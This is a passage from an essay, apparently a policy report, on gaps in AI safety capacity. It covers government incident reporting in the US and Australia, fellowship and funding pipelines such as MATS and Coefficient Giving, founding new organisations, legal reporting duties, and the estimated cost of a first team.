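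The government has few technical staff. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It still has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials say the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. At the $200,000 per person assumed for the other gaps, the budget would pay for 50 people, so a 20-person emergency team would take two-fifths of it.

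### The channel to China, and Australia's planned regulator

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days after the announcement, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI. The two positions are compatible, since rivals can agree to warn each other about accidents without agreeing on rules. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has since suggested dialogue with China as one of the priorities for the new White House AI task force, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

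The channel can pass on a warning only after a developer has warned its own government, so its value depends on domestic reporting as much as on diplomacy. In the Hugging Face case, no American official could have told Beijing before 20 July whose agents were responsible, because OpenAI didn't yet know. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chinese officials might have spent a week suspecting a deliberate American attack.

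Australia plans to go further than the United States. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, but didn't release the findings behind them. It promised an AI safety regulator that could test models independently and impose significant penalties, and said incident reporting would become mandatory. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In November the government had not said what the deadline would be.

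Companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew helps other companies prevent the next incident, but also helps a prosecutor or someone suing the company. The protection will have to be generous enough to encourage early reports without letting a company escape the consequences of carelessness just by reporting promptly. Officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system, which would make that balance harder to strike.

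National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to set out how companies should notify the government, but the bill that would make safety measures compulsory won't reach parliament until 2027. Until the bill passes, an agency that receives another email like September's may have clearer instructions about whom to call, but the new regulator won't be able to penalize the company that sent it.

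## What brings people to a gap once it has been named

Once a gap has been named, people reach jobs in it mainly by four routes: a funder invites proposals, a fellowship trains newcomers, somebody founds an organisation, or a law obliges an employer to act. All four draw on the same pool of people, and the evidence about that pool is puzzling. At the February 2026 summit, leaders of the field broadly agreed that it lacked talent more than money. Yet Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in AI safety, accepts only about 3% of its applicants. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier.

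### Where the shortage is

MATS Research, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors. Such organisations hire only people who need little supervision, and rely on references from trusted colleagues, because they can't spare months for a bad hire. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Juniors often accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice.

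Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks the field is particularly short of founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) says that applications for MATS fellowships grow 1.8-fold a year, but the number of researchers it deploys grows only 1.25-fold. At these rates, the number of applicants per deployed researcher would roughly triple in three years. Kidd thinks founders are scarce because researchers often get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than people who build organisations.

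Kidd's figures would look much the same if the real obstacle were funding or employers' standards. He admits that he has less evidence than he would like and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest. Offers to mentor MATS fellows are growing 2.2-fold a year, even faster than applications. But Kidd says in the discussion of his article that MATS accepted only 27% of would-be mentors for its winter 2026 programme, after accepting all of them in summer 2022. People are evidently willing to supervise, but MATS either considers most of them unsuitable or has no room for them.

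A rival explanation is that AI companies hire the newcomers. More than 40% of the first cohort of Anthropic's own fellowship joined the company full time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, but one would expect a large share from a company's own fellowship. Pivotal's alumni have also gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, think tanks and doctoral programmes. If companies were hiring nearly everyone, other employers would get few applications, but vacancies for general staff reportedly attract hundreds.

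There may be too few posts. If a field of 1,100 people grows by 25 to 30% a year, it adds 275 to 330 posts, or one for every six to nine people finishing a fellowship. If McAleese's count misses half the field, there is still only one new post for every three to five fellows. These ratios overstate the competition somewhat, because some fellows replace people who leave and others go on to a second fellowship.

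The shortage of founders and the shortage of jobs are partly the same problem, because junior people need supervisors and supervisors need employers. Alignment research already has large employers that can hire more people, but in most of the gaps someone has to found an organization first. Kidd's argument is therefore stronger for those gaps than for the field as a whole.

### A funder's call

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, used a typical procedure in its call for work on AI governance. Its *Request for Proposals* asked applicants to spend no more than an hour on an expression of interest, and the funder aimed to reply within three weeks. Successful applicants then spent two to six hours writing a full proposal and waited up to three weeks for another reply. After that, a staff member investigated the project and agreed a budget. An applicant could therefore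 wait six weeks before the investigation started, and would still have to recruit staff after getting the money.

A funding call can move quickly when suitable recipients already exist. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, opened a call for community organisations on 15 June 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. On 1 October, 108 days later, it named 163 recipients who will share $50 million, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The average grant was about $307,000. By contrast, Longview's call on power concentration still listed no recipients almost five months after its deadline.

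Calls for proposals work less well when nobody is in a position to apply. Coefficient Giving generally preferred researchers attached to established institutions. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, though it would consider one with a single focused project. This is a sensible way to protect money, but it is poorly suited to a gap that exists because there are no institutions. Someone who wants to work on preventing coups would do better to propose a specific audit for secret loyalties than an institute for the whole problem.

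Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 and moved more of its staff to finding and filling critical gaps itself. It said it was excited about the projects it had funded, and didn't describe the call as a failure. One plausible reason for the change is that an open call doesn't attract applications for organisations nobody has thought of founding, whereas staff who choose a gap themselves can look for a founder. The drawback is that people with ideas the staff haven't thought of now have one fewer way to reach them.

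### Dependence on one funder

This matters more because Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety. Critics point out that one programme officer's decision can determine whether a group survives, and that groups plan their work around what the funder might think. A commenter on Kidd's article says that Coefficient Giving is the main funder for anyone who wants to expand a lot.

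Having more funders would make good projects more likely to get funded, but it would do the same for harmful ones. If each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good proposals, three funders judging independently would all reject only 2.7% of them (0.3³). But if each funder has a 10% chance of backing a given harmful project, the chance that at least one of the three backs it is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

Funders could reduce the danger by sharing their assessments, though their judgments would then be less independent. The balance also depends on the gap. A useless browser extension does little damage, so work on collective epistemics would probably benefit from many funders. Coup prevention needs more caution because publicity can backfire.

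### New money in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation could become a second very large funder. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values the foundation's stake in OpenAI at around $130 billion. The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, but in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, expects it to invest at least $1 billion over the next year.

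Little of this seems likely to reach the gaps soon. The foundation's programme on "AI resilience" starts with children's safety, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Its support for independent model testing could pay for work on AI character, and its programme on jobs could overlap with plans for sharing income after AGI. But coups and general planning for AI emergencies are not among its initial subjects. The foundation would also be an awkward sponsor for some of the work. Its wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so an auditor who relied on its grants would have a reason to go easy on OpenAI.

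OpenAI has given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The money is for alignment, which already has more people than any other part of the field.

The founders and staff of AI companies, especially Anthropic, may become major donors when they can sell their shares. One adviser to wealthy donors, who would benefit from such gifts, describes a potential windfall of more than $37 billion across many causes. If the money arrives, someone will have to decide where it goes, and a former grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety. New foundations may begin by hiring from existing ones, as the OpenAI Foundation did when it recruited its head of life sciences from Coefficient Giving.

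### A training fellowship

A fellowship selects applicants, pairs them with mentors and pays them to complete a project. They then look for a job. For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS set an application deadline of 7 June and an end date of 4 December, 180 days later. Fellows receive $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and money for computing. It can take several more months for a fellow to become useful to an employer, since some of MATS's interviewees thought three months was too short to tell who can work independently.

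Pivotal's record is fairly typical. Of its 129 alumni from seven cohorts, some took jobs or started doctorates, and a handful founded organisations, including Catalyze Impact, which helps others found AI safety organisations.

It is much harder to tell how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. The Talos Fellowship reports that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) work in the field, but not how many of its rejected applicants do. In a MATS survey, 30% of the alumni who replied said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field another way.

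Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to speed up people's careers, and that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but hasn't published the results. Those investigations may be good, but other funders can't learn from them.

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who were only just accepted with those who only just missed out. Selection is so imprecise near the cut-off that the two groups should be nearly alike, and their later careers are often visible online. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share working in AI safety. Pivotal would need all its fellows from five cohorts, even if every one had been a borderline case, so programmes would have to pool their data.

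She adds that a placement enlarges the field only if the person wouldn't otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have taken the job. If each condition held half the time, independently of the other, Talos's 58 placements would have added 14 or 15 people to the field. In a gap with hardly any candidates, an equally good replacement is less likely, so each placement should add more.

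But fellowships have trouble sending people to such gaps, because fellows tend to work on what their mentors know. OpenAI's fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, lists mostly familiar priorities, such as safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Areas that lack experienced people have few mentors. MATS has started to address this with a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field.

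### A new organisation

Kidd advises would-be founders to write a one-page pitch, collect criticism, and apply to an incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) or to a funder. If getting a grant took three months and hiring took another three, the organisation would open with staff after six months at the earliest.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is one of the best-known successes. It started in 2023 and, by one count, had about 20 researchers two years later. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes one founder as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. The founder of another group, Timaeus, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Both are guesses, but if the first is right, one fellowship place led to about 20 research posts.

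Several commenters on Kidd's article doubt that encouraging more people to found organisations would produce many like Apollo. One warns that founders must constantly make hard judgments without a mentor, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. This commenter struggles to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder, though another asks whether Apollo had one when it began.

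Another commenter argues that founding an organisation is most valuable where nobody else is dealing with a problem, but that incubators and rounds of feedback may steer people towards ideas that advisers already recognise. Founders are then likely to start a fifth company that evaluates models instead of doing something new. Published lists of gaps can help, because a founder with an unfamiliar idea can point to one. Kidd also wants funders to issue funding calls specifically for new organisations, with examples of what they would like to see. Forethought's 2026 list already supplies such examples.

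### A legal duty

A law can create posts without waiting for an applicant or a donor, but it takes longer than the other routes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the first posts came about three years later, when the European AI Office opened in 2024. A year after it opened, McAleese counted 50 full-time equivalents there.

Laws that require reporting create far fewer jobs. New York's RAISE Act, which took its final form in 2026, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents from January 2027, and a company can add this duty to an existing lawyer's job. A lawyer who doesn't work weekends could still report a Friday evening incident on time, because only 64 hours pass between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. If six large developers each hired one full-time person and a half-time deputy, the law would create the equivalent of nine full-time jobs in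 companies, plus a few for officials to read the reports.

A law that required a trained person to be on duty at every hour would create more jobs. Each company would need at least five people, so six companies would need at least 30. Legislators who want to fill a gap should therefore specify the staff or the hours of cover as well as the deadline.

The external audits promised in the White House accord would also create some jobs, though the accord isn't a law. If an audit took four people three months, auditing all six signatories once a year would take only six people working full time. The harder part would be finding auditors who know how to look for a secret loyalty.

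Officials can also take on a new task alongside their existing jobs, as the members of the US Super Intelligence Force did. This makes them responsible for the work but doesn't add any staff to do it.

### What a first team would cost

*Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fellowship pays people who do this kind of technical work $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend would come to $200,200 over a full year. The table uses these rates for a team of five, two of whom are engineers who need computing. The 30% for overheads is an assumption.

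| Cost over two years | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5 × $3,850 × 104 weeks | $2,002,000 |
| Payroll taxes, benefits, office and administration | 30% of pay | $600,600 |
| Computing | 2 × $15,000 × 24 months | $720,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,322,600** |

Excluding computing, the team would cost about $2.6 million, or $260,000 per person a year. The $200,000 assumed for the other gaps, including overheads, would therefore be too low for a team paid at this rate. At the MATS stipend, the five would receive $600,000 over two years, but that stipend is for people in training rather than a senior lawyer or an experienced manager.

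The full budget comes to about $1.7 million a year, within the $200,000 to $2 million that Coefficient Giving usually offers for a first grant lasting one or two years. The largest typical grant from the Alignment Project, £1 million, would cover less than half of the two-year total. Funding one such team for each of the eight gaps (four larger and four smaller) would cost about $27 million over two years, less than 3% of what the OpenAI Foundation expects to invest in a single year. A cost this small supports the summit leaders' view that money isn't the main constraint, at least for first teams.

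### Should the next posts be research posts?

In 2025 a Washington advocate, whose own group was about to run out of money, argued that AI governance already had too many researchers. From the websites and LinkedIn profiles of organisations in the field, he counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He left out his own group's ten staff, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

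He reasoned that governance research achieves little until someone persuades a decision-maker to use it. An extra researcher who helps a thousand advocates do their jobs slightly better may be very valuable, but one who helps only 50 is far less so. He also thought that researchers who spend a few hours a week on advocacy get too little practice to be good at it.

The seriousness of the imbalance depends on how much advocacy contributes to policy influence. Suppose that influence is proportional to A^s × R^(1−s), where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and s is the weight on advocacy. The best share of advocates is then s. If both kinds of work matter equally (s = 0.5), the current division achieves 82% of the influence the same people could have with the best division. If advocacy has three times the weight of research (s = 0.75), it achieves only 52%. We can't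 tell from the ratio of advocates to researchers alone which case is closer to the truth.

The count is also rough because it relies on job titles and quick judgments about who works on AI governance. The author didn't publish the list, so few people can check it. One grantmaker replies that even full-time advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked, and often disagree about which ones did. That weakens the claim that practice makes advocates much better, but it isn't a reason to prefer research that nobody reads.

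Whether a gap most needs research or advocacy depends on whether there is a proposal to advocate. Britain already has draft powers for an AI emergency, so another paper on why such powers are needed would probably add less than someone who can get a good version through Parliament. Governance after AGI has few proposals ready to advocate, so it still needs research, though the next person to hire there may be a lawyer who can draft a bill. Many of the people needed across the gaps would be in other roles, such as a duty officer who answers an emergency line or an engineer who keeps a fact-checking tool running.
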